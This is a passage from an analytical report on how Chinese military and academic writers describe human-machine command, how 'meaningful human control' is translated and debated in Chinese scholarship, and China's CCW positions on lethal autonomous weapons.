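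The verb in 人机结合 (jiéhé, "join" or "combine") suggests that the human and machine contributions remain distinct. The March 2021 PLA Daily article on precision strikes uses it to describe adding human judgement to the machines' search for targets.

人机融合 (rónghé, "melt together" or "fuse") goes further. Iida summarises an article of 21 January 2020 in which Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen compare today's command software to an external tool of the brain, because it gathers, processes and passes on information. They expect it to be replaced by a "command brain", an extension of the human brain that takes part in every stage of command. People and machines would then normally decide together. Commanders would find it harder to set aside such a system than to ignore a tool's advice, because it would already have shaped how they see the battle.

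Academic writers use "fusion" more broadly. Li Zhe, Wang Ke and colleagues (2025), whose review *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* covers military, medical and driving applications, divide fusion into human-led, machine-led and collaborative decisions, so both collaborative and machine-led decisions count as fusion. In *人工智能在军事对抗中的应用进展* ("Application progress of artificial intelligence in military confrontation"), Zhang Zhimin, Shi Feifei and colleagues treat a high degree of fusion as the next research task. They hope to achieve “1+1>2”, a performance goal that does not address who is responsible.

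有人/无人协同 ("crewed-uncrewed teaming") refers to vehicles with people aboard (有人) working with vehicles without (无人). Zhao and Lü distinguish three levels of teaming. At the lowest, the crewed side receives data directly from the drone's sensors. At the next, it also controls the drone's payload, and at the highest, it controls the drone's actions as well. The levels don't indicate how much the drone does by itself.

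| Term | Example | The person's part | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人机协同, collaboration | Chen, Xu and Li in the PLA Daily, 2023 | Outwits the enemy commander | Sorts data, simulates the enemy, helps to plan tasks |
| 人机结合, combination | PLA Daily, 2021 | Judges which targets matter | Recognises targets and predicts their movements |
| 人机融合, fusion | Xu, Yang and Hu, 2020, as summarised by Iida | Decides jointly with the system | Takes part in every stage of command |
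| 有人/无人协同, crewed-uncrewed teaming | Zhao and Lü in the PLA Daily, 2023 | Settles the plan, confirms key events, corrects deviations | Drafts plans, passes on orders and carries them out |

Iida found that authors did not agree on a name for shared decision-making. He took this as a sign that they had not settled how people and AI should divide the work, and expected the vocabulary to become uniform once they had. The four terms therefore should not be read as a scale from more human control to less.

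### Qian Xuesen's formula

Chinese writers on human-machine systems often use the formula 人机结合、以人为主 ("combine human and machine, with the human as the main part"), which they credit to Qian Xuesen. Qian, one of the best-known Chinese scientists of the twentieth century, did foundational work in strategic weapons and in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

The formula belongs to a method that Qian called "metasynthesis from the qualitative to the quantitative" (从定性到定量综合集成法). Experts begin with judgements drawn from experience, then use data and computer models to test and refine them. The people involved mainly analyse a complicated problem, such as an economy, and do not have to authorize weapons fire. Lu Mingsen's *“从定性到定量综合集成法”的形成与发展* ("The formation and development of 'metasynthesis'", 2005) traces how Qian later expanded the method into a "workshop hall" (综合集成研讨厅), a system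 in which experts work through such problems together with the help of computers.

The formula's wording is fairly secure, but it is unconfirmed which half Qian himself put first. Dai Ruwei (2011) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *社会智能科学的形成和发展* ("The formation and development of social intelligence science"), describes Qian's metasynthesis methodology as “以人为主、人机结合” ("with the human as the main part, human and machine combined"), which reverses the two halves. The order makes little difference to the meaning, since 以人为主 ranks people above machines in either position.

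以人为主 is easy to confuse with 以人为本 ("people-centred"), which differs by one character and is the policy principle that technology serves people and people remain responsible for it. 以人为主 means that humans do the main part of some work, and its opposite is 以人为辅 ("with the human as the assistant"). A person can do the main part of an analysis without having authority over how anyone uses it, so the phrase does not by itself give anyone the right to stop a weapon.

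The Chinese engineers Chen Ying and Lu Yongxiang (1995), in *人机一体化系统科学与技术* ("The science and technology of human-machine integrated systems"), proposed a system that was “以人为中心” ("centred on the human") but in which people and machines cooperated as equals, whereas Qian made the human the senior partner. People and machines would perceive, think and decide together, each doing what it did best. Although this was a civilian proposal for better machinery, it is close to what some officers later wrote about command.

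Military researchers have reused Qian's method most directly in strategic assessment. *综合集成研讨厅的研究现状及AI时代发展机遇* ("The workshop hall: research status and development opportunities in the AI era"), from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, acknowledges that interest in the hall has cooled as computer science has advanced. It considers whether the idea is out of date and proposes combining the hall with big data, knowledge management and AI. This use is faithful to the original, since experts would still debate a large question with time to think.

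Si Libu offers a looser echo in the PLA Daily of 20 April 2023, when discussing how a commander recognises the right moment to attack. Si writes that opportunities are easier to find after “计算机的定量分析和指挥员的定性思考” ("quantitative analysis by computers and qualitative thinking by the commander"). This divides the work as Qian's method does, although Si does not mention him. Si's commander, however, must act before the moment passes and so has no time for a seminar.

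A PLA Daily article of 11 February 2020 reverses this formula for intelligence work. It calls for data cleaning, information searches and pattern recognition to move from labour-intensive work that is 以人为主 (with people in the main role) to autonomous work that is 以人为辅 (with people as assistants). It also contrasts informatized war, which has people in the loop, with intelligentized war, which has “数据在回路中” ("data in the loop"). The reversal covers the preparation of intelligence and not the order to fire, although whoever later chose a target would be choosing from what the machines had found. The article still shows that PLA authors don't treat 以人为主 as a rule for every stage of an operation.

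There is also reason for caution in calling Qian the founder of a Chinese school of AI. *Between the Human and the Machinic (2025)*, a book chapter on his ideas about human and machine thinking, warns against taking his importance for the history of AI for granted. It notes a recent fashion for rediscovering him as someone who foresaw current technology, which can separate his ideas from their original context, the design of large systems for managing society and the state. An officer who quotes Qian on AI weapons is using his reputation to address a question his method was not designed to answer.

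### One command decision, step by step

Zhao and Lü's article on crewed-uncrewed teaming gives the most useful account of who does what, because it follows a decision from the first data to the correction of mistakes. The commander sits in a crewed vehicle or aircraft and leads a formation that includes uncrewed ones. The commander must operate the crewed platform, decide the formation's plan, assign tasks and correct whatever goes wrong. Zhao and Lü think doing all this manually would overload the commander and could make the mission fail, so they want to build an AI system into the crewed platform.

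The work would then run roughly as follows:

1. **The commander sets the aim.** More exactly, the commander has an intention, within a mission that presumably comes from higher headquarters. The system has to identify that intention correctly from the commander's instructions.
2. **The system generates the options.** It processes information about the battlefield, predicts changes, assesses threats and “自动生成针对性的行动计划” ("automatically generates targeted action plans"). When the threats change, it plans again in real time.
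3. **The commander chooses.** The system offers recommendations, and the commander makes the final decision on the plan (最终确定).
4. **The system issues the orders.** It turns the commander's intention into instructions that the uncrewed platforms can read, and sends each instruction to the right one.
5. **The platforms act and the commander supervises.** The uncrewed platforms carry out their tasks with some autonomy. The commander confirms key events and corrects deviations, with the system helping to control the action.

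In the second step, the method designers choose for recommending plans determines which plans the commander sees. A commander who receives two plans can reject both, but will probably not think of a third while under fire and driving a vehicle. Research on this step is active. *作战方案智能推荐方法综述* ("A review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational plans"; Jiao Pengbo, Luo Zhihao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems that search through possible plans, reach one by reasoning or learn from data.

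This arrangement gives the commander a veto over the plan, since it would make little sense to give someone the final decision without the power to refuse. Whether the commander can also veto a particular shot depends on whether firing counts as one of the “关键事件” ("key events") that the commander confirms, which Zhao and Lü do not list. They cite a foreign system that lets one airborne commander manage several drones and alerts that person when the mission reaches a critical decision point. Somebody must have told the software which points are critical, and the commander would never be asked to confirm an attack that the software did not flag. Zhao and Lü also do not explain whether a drone must wait if the commander is too busy to reply.

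A duty to understand the system's reasoning is harder to find. Zhao and Lü expect the commander to understand a plan well enough to choose it, but they do not require the system to explain its reasoning or the commander to check the data. They mainly aim to reduce the commander's workload, but a commander who sees less of the raw information may also notice fewer mistakes. Li Zhe and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting how AI systems learn and decide as one of the technology's current limitations. The civilian psychologists Zhu Ao, Liu Huashuo and colleagues (2025) address the human side more directly. In *迈向人机共生时代* ("Towards an era of human-machine symbiosis"), they warn against trusting a machine too much or too little, and treat the division of decision-making power as a separate unsolved problem.

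The demand for training is the closest military equivalent to a duty to understand. The November 2021 article summarised by CNA, which left planning and final decisions to people, called for officers to learn to use AI decision aids correctly and skilfully so that they could seize the initiative. As a by-product, such training might also make officers better at spotting unlawful recommendations.

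Zhao and Lü clearly require an efficient division of work. The system should take on some or even most of the repetitive calculations that need a fast response, while the commander concentrates on decisions that need flexibility. By the same reasoning, more human control over a machine sometimes wastes a person's attention. When a long-range reconnaissance drone helps a ground unit fire missiles or artillery, the unit needs only the drone's data. Controlling the drone's payload or flight would distract the unit from its own job and might make the combined force less effective.

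That is a sensible way to organise a battery, but none of the five steps requires anyone to ask the lawyers' questions: whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The commander could consider them at the third step, and other PLA rules may require this, but the requirement is not part of the meaning of 协同.

### Why PLA authors keep people in charge

The most common argument for human command is that people do parts of it better than machines. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces, in an April 2019 article that Iida summarises, argued that machines cannot surpass people in creativity, thought and the ability to handle the unexpected. He concluded that people would remain the deciders, designers and commanders of war, at the centre of the OODA cycle. Li Minghai of the National Defense University made a similar division in January 2019,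 crediting people with creativity, flexibility and initiative, and machines with speed, accuracy and resistance to fatigue. He therefore argued that people should make the high-level decisions that call for something like artistry.

This argument for human command is about winning, so it holds only while people perform better than machines. Li expected that to change. He thought that once neural networks (software that learns from examples) had developed far enough, AI could make strategic decisions without human involvement. He could therefore favour human command for now and describe its eventual end without contradicting himself.

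A second military reason is that AI makes mistakes. Several *PLA Daily* articles in 2019 pointed out that an algorithm rests on assumptions fixed in advance, so it may cope badly with situations its designers did not foresee. Uncertain information, or false information planted by the enemy, could also lead it to the wrong conclusion. Another *PLA Daily* article, published on 4 July 2019, called military AI a “双刃剑” ("double-edged sword") and urged close attention to its hidden weaknesses. Zhang Long's *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appeared in the navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, as part of a series meant to help naval personnel understand intelligent warfare.

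Unreliability could also be a legal problem, since a system that an enemy can fool might attack civilians. The 2019 argument Iida cites seems to come mainly from a worry about losing. It gives a reason to keep a person in charge where the machine performs badly, but not where it performs well.

The political arguments depend less on how well the machines perform. The Maoist view is that "决定战争胜负的主要因素是人而不是物" ("the main factor deciding victory or defeat is people, not things"). The PLA Daily repeated it on 30 March 2023 in an article on people's war, the doctrine of relying on a mobilised population. The article is not about AI, and by "people" it means the masses who support a just war rather than operators at a console. Still, an officer brought up on this doctrine would find it awkward to announce that machines now decide wars. Wang's article shows the doctrine's influence. Iida reports that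 it bases its argument on people's "subjective initiative" (主观能动性), a standard phrase of Chinese Marxism for the human capacity to act on the world and change it.

The doctrine that people decide wars is compatible with different degrees of human control over weapons. The article of 4 July 2019 argues that intelligent weapons do not reduce the human role, because “人的部分功能被转移物化在武器之中” ("some human functions have been transferred into and embodied in weapons"). On this view, the weapon extends a person's limbs and brain, and a missile that chooses its own target still expresses human power because people designed it. An author can therefore affirm the doctrine without giving anyone the ability to stop the missile. Foreign readers who find the slogan in a Chinese article on AI need to check what the article says people actually do.

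The other political reason is Party command, which Kania thought would make leaders reluctant to hand decisions to machines. The Party exercises command through political commissars and the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is normally the Party's leader. No officer gives this reason in the articles Iida summarises. The principle may be too obvious to state, or officers may not connect it with handing decisions to machines, and it is unclear from the articles which explanation is right. It is therefore safer to treat Party command as a plausible explanation from an outside analyst.

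Neither political argument protects the people a weapon might hit, because a commissar's approval would satisfy the Party whether or not the attack was lawful.

### Machine speed and the retreat to planning

The authors who expect people to withdraw from the fastest decisions also reason from victory. Yuan Yi of the Academy of Military Science and two co-authors set out the clearest version in the *PLA Daily* of 18 April 2019, as Iida reports. They separated decisions by level:

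- **Tactical decisions**, such as selecting a target and permitting fire, were passing to AI fastest because people react too slowly. Yuan and his co-authors thought AI systems should receive command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence. People should directly command tactical actions that were politically sensitive, had a special purpose or took place in a complex environment.
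- **Campaign decisions**, such as making operational plans, assigning tasks and allocating resources, would pass to AI in part, which would save labour and time.
- **Strategic decisions**, including appointments, when to start or end a war and the control of weapons of mass destruction, should stay in human hands. AI should only assist with them, however good it became.

The second and third levels look much like what other authors call human leadership. At the first, humans give up the decisions that arms-control negotiators care about most, namely whom to attack and when to fire. Yuan and his co-authors regard slow human command at this level as a cause of failure, and do not treat the human role as worth preserving for its own sake. Under their exceptions, a politically sensitive strike needs a human commander, but an ordinary one against an incoming aircraft may not, even though a wrong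 decision could kill just as many people. Political sensitivity seems to play part of the role that Kania attributed to Party control, although they make no such connection in Iida's summary.

Speed also strains the chain of command. Dong Jianmin, writing in *China National Defense News* in February 2019, shared the view that unaided commanders are too slow, and thought the supreme command could no longer direct everything down to the smallest units. If he was right, the Party would have to choose between speed and the centralised control that might keep machines in check. He proposed that humans and machines share decision-making, supported by systems that prompt the commander to decide.

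In a 2018 article, Li Fenglei and colleagues at CASIC predicted that people would withdraw to the rear and machines would become the main performers of tactics at the front. Zhao Xiangang (co-author of the step-by-step account above) and You Bitao argued in July 2019 that the relationship was changing from master and servant to partners, and that uncrewed forces would sometimes carry out tasks independently. In their 2023 article, Zhao and Lü wanted the uncrewed platform to be both a “伙伴” ("partner") and an extended “臂膀” ("arm") of the crewed one. The two terms imply different degrees of independence, since only a partner may act on its own judgement. The article keeps the commander's authority over the plan, so a person still commands the formation despite the change in vocabulary since 2019.

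Iida found no consensus between those who would let AI into higher levels of command as it improved and those who wanted people to keep the high-level decisions permanently. He also cites the Japanese scholar Asano Ryo, who saw a divide in the PLA between enthusiastic theorists and reluctant practitioners. This is a reason to read the articles with caution, since theorists write most of them. Iida saw no sign in 2020 that the PLA was organising units or deploying equipment on the assumption of intelligentized warfare.

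Ethical arguments take up little of this debate. In November 2019 Zhao Xiangang and Liu Xiaoxing published an article on how uncrewed operations affect the ethics of war. Iida cites it for the concern that leaders may go to war more readily if they expect fewer casualties on their own side. Keeping people in charge of weapons does not resolve this concern, because it would apply even if a careful pilot approved every shot a drone fired.

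The defence ministry's March 2026 statement comes closer to an ethical case for human control because it appeals to ethical restraint and accountability. In it, Jiang also objected to letting AI “过度影响战争决策” ("excessively influence decisions on war"), but did not say how much influence would be excessive. The objection could apply to planning as well as to firing weapons. Zhao and Lü recommend that a staff system write all the options and an officer sign the plan, but the system could still excessively influence the decision.

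## "Meaningful human control" in Chinese scholarship

Meaningful human control is meant to rule out approval that is only formal, such as when an officer signs a plan written by software without understanding it well enough to answer for its results. The NGO Article 36 wanted it to be a legal requirement for individual attacks, as Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Chinese-speaking scholars have translated the phrase in several ways. Some want to make it law, while others study how states use it in negotiations.

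### The Chinese renderings

The closest translation of "meaningful human control" is 有意义的人类控制. In everyday Chinese, 有意义 ("having meaning") describes a worthwhile activity or a significant result, and 人类 means human beings in general. Like the English "meaningful", 有意义 implies that the control should be more than nominal but doesn't indicate how much is needed.

The ICRC uses this wording in *自主武器系统* ("Autonomous weapon systems", 2017), the Chinese edition of its report on an expert meeting of March 2014. The Chinese text came out more than three years after the English summary, but Chinese officials had already encountered the idea at the meeting. The foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology each sent someone. Niu Yifeng of the university was one of two speakers in the session on military usefulness. Participants in that session agreed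 that human control over targeting was important but found “有意义的人类控制” not clear enough. The meeting's rules kept remarks anonymous, so Niu's own view is unknown.

Two mainland works use the same translation. One is Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023), *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The alliance politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"). The other is Wang Zhitao (2024), *论自主武器的人道主义规制* ("On the humanitarian regulation of autonomous weapons"), a law article by an author at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials.

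In Taiwan, the political scientist Lin Hsin-hsuan (2024) uses 有意義之人為控制 in *AI自主性武器系統之國際規範秩序* ("The international normative order for autonomous AI weapon systems"). In mainland characters and grammar this would be 有意义的人为控制. 人为 means "done by people", as in the Chinese for "human error". It puts slightly more weight on a person doing something, whereas 人类 emphasises that the controller is human and not a machine. The difference is too small to support a legal argument, but a search for one form misses the other.

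United Nations documents present a similar problem. The Chinese text of the UN Secretary-General's report on LAWS (2024) calls them 致命自主武器系统, without the 性 in the usual Chinese name, 致命性自主武器系统. It is unconfirmed whether UN translators have a fixed rendering of "meaningful human control". This has some importance because the concept gained considerable ground in states' submissions to that report, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

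Other variants change the adjective, the noun or both:

| Chinese | Literal sense | Who uses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 有意义的人类控制 | meaningful human control | ICRC, Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, Wang | How much control is enough |
| 有意義之人為控制 | meaningful control by people | Lin, in Taiwan | The same |
| 适当的人类控制 | appropriate human control | ICRC | Who decides what suits the circumstances |
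| 有效控制 | effective control | ICRC, on weapons in service | Whether the operator understands the attack |
| 有意义的人类监督 | meaningful human supervision | A speaker at the ICRC meeting | Whether the supervisor can stop the weapon |
| 有效的人类监管 | effective human oversight | Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, on developed countries' claims | Whether anyone is present during the attack |
| 人类控制 | human control | Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, in their title | Any minimum at all |

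### When "meaningful" becomes "effective" or disappears

Replacing 有意义 ("meaningful") with 有效 ("effective") changes the question. The ICRC's 2016 paper used 有效控制 ("effective control") when discussing weapons already in service. Such control might depend on the usual limits on task, space and time, on how well a weapon can tell targets apart, and on whether people can still communicate with it, which is especially hard under water.

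An engineer can test most of these conditions, such as whether a loitering munition stays inside its search area and whether a stop command reaches it. But an operator with a reliable stop command may not know what the munition is about to hit. That operator has effective control in the engineering sense, though it would be hard to call the control meaningful.

"Effective" can also be the stricter word. An operator who fully understands an attack, but whose order to abort arrives too late, has little effective control over it. The term 有效控制 also names a test in international law for whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions, so a lawyer could read "effective human control" as a claim about liability, while an engineer could take it to be about equipment.

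"Appropriate" makes the amount of control depend on the circumstances. The American speaker at the 2014 meeting said that the right amount could vary with the weapon, its surroundings and the kind of force. The ICRC's translators render the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as 适度的人类判断. 适度 means "in due measure", so it suggests avoiding too much judgment as well as too little, which the English does not. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues generally keep the American phrase separate from "human control", but they once ask what "适度的" human control would be, combining the American adjective with the campaigners' noun.

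Without the word "meaningful", almost any arrangement counts as human control. Britain told the ICRC meeting that its weapons would always be under human control, and that for existing automated weapons this could consist of people setting the operating parameters in advance. By that standard, a ship's gun that fires automatically is under human control if someone programmed it beforehand.

The noun can also change. Wang describes meaningful human control as emphasising “人类对自主武器的监管”, or "human oversight" in the article's English abstract. 监管 is also the usual word for the regulation of banks, where the regulator does not approve each payment. 监管 of a weapon could take place in a laboratory or a ministry, months before an attack. Translating the word back into English as "control" may give the impression that someone is supervising the weapon in combat.

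The loop terms raise a related problem in the ICRC's Chinese edition. For weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop, it uses phrases meaning that the weapon needs human intervention (需要人类干预), permits it (可进行人类干预) or does not need it (无需人类干预). The first group includes a homing munition that someone launches towards a location, where it searches for and attacks all its programmed targets, such as tanks. A Chinese reader could easily think that a person intervenes in each attack, although the person's involvement ends at launch.

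### Two coalitions and one phrase

Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues treat human control mainly as a bargaining position. Their paper was published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese partner in the unofficial dialogue behind Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). None of the three authors gives Tsinghua as an affiliation. Zhu worked at the Qiyuan Laboratory and Qiao-Franco at universities in the Netherlands and Denmark, while Su was an undergraduate at Chang'an University. A state social science fund supported the research, but that does not make the argument a government view.

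They used GGE documents, 21 interviews with members of national delegations and their notes from observing six GGE meetings. They found that the group had once been stuck in circular arguments about the words "autonomous", "automatic" and "intelligent". Human control gave delegates a new subject to discuss, and the concept's vagueness gave each side “弹性空间” ("elastic space") to present its own position.

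One coalition formed around the United States. The United States at first used the term "human judgment", and in April 2018 it argued that no fixed standard could suit every situation. According to Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, pressure from campaigners and developing countries then led developed countries to gradually accept the term "human control". In June 2021 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan submitted their first joint paper, which still emphasised human judgment. In March 2022 these five countries and South Korea put forward voluntary principles and good practices that called for human oversight throughout development, testing and operation, and for training the people who use the weapons.

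The claim that these countries accepted "control" seems too strong for the United States. The Lieber Institute lists the country among the critics of meaningful human control and reports its objection to "a focus on 'control'". The United States may have tolerated the term in negotiations without accepting it as a legal test.

The other coalition began with six developing states, including Costa Rica and the Philippines. They had lost patience with the slow progress of the Non-Aligned Movement, a much larger group of developing countries, and submitted their own paper in June 2021. By December 2022 the coalition had grown to 13 developing states. It wanted a binding treaty to keep autonomous weapons from targeting people. It also wanted legal rules to make such weapons predictable, reliable and explainable enough for meaningful human control.

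The two coalitions used similar words to support opposite positions. According to Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, the developed countries believed that current weapons were already under “有意义的人类控制” and that technical progress would reduce the remaining risks. If so, the standard did not require them to give up anything. The 13 states wanted to use it to outlaw weapons before anyone fielded them.

Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues give three reasons for the split.

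The United States and its allies have invested in military automation since the 1970s. They expect it to speed up intelligence work, make strikes more precise and save soldiers' lives. Countries with shrinking populations also have reason to replace expensive personnel. Poorer states lack the training data, money and weapons platforms to compete, so they would lose little from a treaty that restrains everyone.

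Human control involves difficult ethical, legal and technical questions, and some states have few resources for negotiating them. Some delegations consist of one diplomat or even an intern. An official from a developing country told the researchers that governing LAWS was not a priority for many states. Some of the weaker states make up for their lack of expertise by appointing campaigners as advisers, and these campaigners prefer a ban.

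The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific, which seriously harmed local people's health. In 2017 a Russian general said his country had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. The Palestinian delegation feared that rich countries would develop autonomous weapons and test them elsewhere. Argentina complained at the CCW that countries that import weapons are less able to assess them than countries that make them.

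The first reason is the most convincing, although it fits China badly. China has the money and technology for autonomous weapons, yet in 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using a narrow class of them. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues place China in neither coalition. They mention its 2021 position paper on military AI only later, alongside NATO and Pentagon documents, as an example of large powers and military organisations tightening oversight through soft ethical rules. Their theory of why states disagree about human control would be stronger if it also explained their own country's position.

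In their second reason, the lack of diplomats seems to explain why a state might stay silent, but not why it would demand a ban. The researchers explain the demand by citing anger at the rich countries and the influence of campaigners. That is plausible for some of the 13 states, but most developing countries are just as short of experts and did not join. The two interviews that the paper cites individually also took place in April 2017, four years before either coalition submitted its first joint paper. They can show that the resentment already existed, but not what made particular states join in 2021.

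Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues favour putting ethics first (“伦理先行”) but do not set their own test for a lawful strike. They cite as a precedent the CCW protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. They describe it as a victory of moral politics over power politics, but a narrow one, since armed forces may still use powerful lasers against satellites. They think a new protocol on LAWS is possible but doubt that states will agree to strict requirements for human control.

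### Existing law or a principle that needs a treaty

Wang calls meaningful human control the core concept of arms control for autonomous weapons and proposes a CCW protocol to make it a binding principle. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues consider such a protocol unlikely. Wang's proposal implies that meaningful human control does not yet bind states by itself. He therefore treats it as an emerging principle whose moral foundations he finds in Kant's philosophy of moral responsibility and human dignity.

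Wang also criticises the concept, arguing that its elements and legal application are unclear, which greatly weakens its practical effect. He identifies two faults. The first is “基本要素孤立化”, the "isolation" of the concept's basic elements. A working off-switch, for instance, is of little use to an operator who lacks the information to know when to press it, so a checklist that counts the two separately could approve a badly controlled weapon. The second is too much focus on the process by which a weapon operates, which could lead regulators to examine every stage of its use but pay too little attention to how dangerous that kind of weapon is.

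Wang's remedy is "分级分类" regulation, which sorts weapons by grade and category. He bases it on the work of Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who also attended the 2014 ICRC meeting. The English abstract refers to "Noel Sharkey's Principle of Distinction", which is confusing because distinction is also a rule of humanitarian law. The Chinese text uses 区分理论 ("theory of differentiation"), not 区分原则, the term for the legal rule. Wang probably means Sharkey's scale of human supervision, which runs from a person deliberating over each target to a weapon that selects and attacks targets alone.

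A graded law could set different tests for different weapons, such as human approval of each strike for weapons that attack people, but only a chance to intervene for guns that shoot down missiles. Wang would add national and international reviews and several forms of accountability. However, under the CCW's consensus rule, a country that dislikes the grade given to its own weapons could block the protocol.

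In Taiwan, Lin expresses a similar frustration with the CCW. After comparing how the United States, China, Germany, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch define autonomous weapons, Lin concludes that the proposals over which CCW members are deadlocked can no longer deal adequately with the risks. Lin suggests new rules for military algorithms, guided by the principles of meaningful human control and accountability. The article's attention to reviewing weapon algorithms suggests that Lin would assess human control mainly through a weapon's design, before it is used.

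Such a review would be hard to carry out. Speakers at the 2014 ICRC meeting pointed out that no standard method existed for testing autonomous systems, and that systems become less predictable as people give them more power to decide. A reviewer might approve an algorithm after thousands of simulations and still not know how it would behave in urban combat.

Long Kun, who co-wrote the 2019 review of Paul Scharre's book, and Xu Nengwu, also of the National University of Defense Technology, published an article on arms control for LAWS in 2020. The legal status they give meaningful human control is unconfirmed and cannot be determined from the earlier review.

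One speaker at the 2014 meeting went further, arguing that human rights law and humanitarian law already require human control and human decisions, “明示和默示地” ("explicitly and implicitly"). Participants also called for a new legal norm that would prescribe and define meaningful human control. The two positions are compatible, because existing law may require some control without settling how much. Others thought existing law was sufficient, perhaps with more guidance on testing and legal review.

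In its 2016 paper, the ICRC traced the disagreement to the difficult question of whether human control during a weapon's development and deployment can make up for having little or none once the weapon is operating. It asked whether people need only program the weapon with certain parameters and choose where to use it, or must judge every attack. The ICRC left that question open, but preferred that states set limits on autonomy by working out what human control requires.

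### Responsibility, dignity and the trouble with vagueness

The best Chinese case for the concept combines Wang's two themes, responsibility and dignity. The responsibility argument starts with war crimes law, which generally requires knowledge or intent for a conviction. If a weapon chooses its own targets, the people behind it may have had neither. The ICRC points out that a programmer cannot know the circumstances in which someone will later use the weapon. Requiring people to understand the weapon and limit its use would make it harder for them to plead ignorance afterwards. This is probably the best way to understand Wang's claim that the concept clarifies who is responsible.

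The same ICRC paper also makes a counterargument, concluding that there can be no accountability gap as long as a person took part in the decision to deploy and can be held responsible for it. A commander who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town is responsible for the result. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing that its effects are unpredictable may also be responsible. On this view, prosecutors do not need a new standard. A supporter of meaningful control could reply that a standard for control would apply before the attack, whereas a trial takes place after people have died.

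Some participants in the ICRC meeting argued from dignity that the way of killing matters even when the target is lawful, and that a person must continue to make the decision to take a life. Unlike the PLA authors' argument from human skill, this argument would still apply to a perfectly accurate weapon. It would also seem to require a person to decide on each human target, which is stricter than oversight through design and training. However, it gives little reason to worry about a gun that destroys only missiles.

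The objection to all this is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to bind anyone and lets states pursue their own interests. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection, though they do not reject the concept. Rich states can choose a meaning that their existing weapons satisfy, while weaker states can choose one that restrains competitors they cannot match. A phrase that both groups could agree on would give an officer very little guidance on whether to activate a weapon.

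One possible reply is that humanitarian law already uses open standards. Proportionality, for example, also requires a judgment in each case, and participants in the 2014 meeting regarded it as one of the hardest rules to interpret and apply. But the comparison is limited, because proportionality has a treaty text under which commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, while meaningful human control has no agreed list of things to weigh. Wang's grades would supply part of that list if states could agree on them.

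The complaint about interests is weaker than the complaint about vagueness, because a state may support a good rule for selfish reasons. Argentina's point about importers would be valid even if Argentina also hoped to slow down richer countries. It also creates a problem for the campaigners' standard. If meaningful control depends on understanding a weapon, a country that buys one without access to its software may be unable to exercise that control. A strict rule could then make the most sophisticated weapons lawful only for the states that build them, unless exporters had to share what they know.

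Even if "meaningful human control" were clearly defined, the speed of combat would make it hard to exercise, as it already does for the crews of missile-defence guns. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues think large powers may give machines more authority to fire in what they call “极速战” ("hyperwar"). They also note that the large powers have no agreement on AI-enabled strikes against sensitive targets, so a weapon that misidentified a dam, a power station or a hospital could cause needless civilian harm.

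## The five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon

Supporters of meaningful human control want to settle how much control is enough. China's diplomats at the United Nations have instead mostly described a weapon over which people have no control at all. They listed five characteristics of such a weapon in an April 2018 position paper and repeated the list almost word for word in 2022, though for a different purpose.

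### From a definition to two classes

At a CCW session in December 2016, before it drew up the list, China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the one on blinding lasers, "to fill the legal gap". Kania quoted that statement in April 2018 in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. She pointed out that China's new position paper no longer backed a protocol and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms".

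A few days after submitting that paper, on 13 April 2018, the delegation told the GGE that it did want a protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the delegation stressed that the ban would cover use only. States could therefore still develop and build such weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements are compatible if a "fully autonomous" weapon in the diplomatic sense must have all five characteristics, since few swarms would.

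Listing characteristics was common at the time. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) had urged the group to identify characteristics and not to negotiate a definition. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a campaigners' archive, includes proposed working definitions from Russia and Ireland and a paper on categories from Estonia and Finland. China's list was unusual in how much a weapon had to do to qualify as unacceptable.

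The 2022 version dates from a year in which Russia blocked formal work at the March session, and the chair had to hold informal online meetings instead (Acheson, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, 2022). Before the July session, China, Russia, a group of seven European states and a group of developing states each submitted a new paper. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, included these papers in its updated comparison, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

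China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), UN document CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6, describes the subject of the talks as "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", a far larger group than the weapons China described in 2018. The paper proposes dividing autonomous weapons into an unacceptable class, which states should prohibit, and an acceptable class, which they should regulate. The five characteristics now describe only the unacceptable class.

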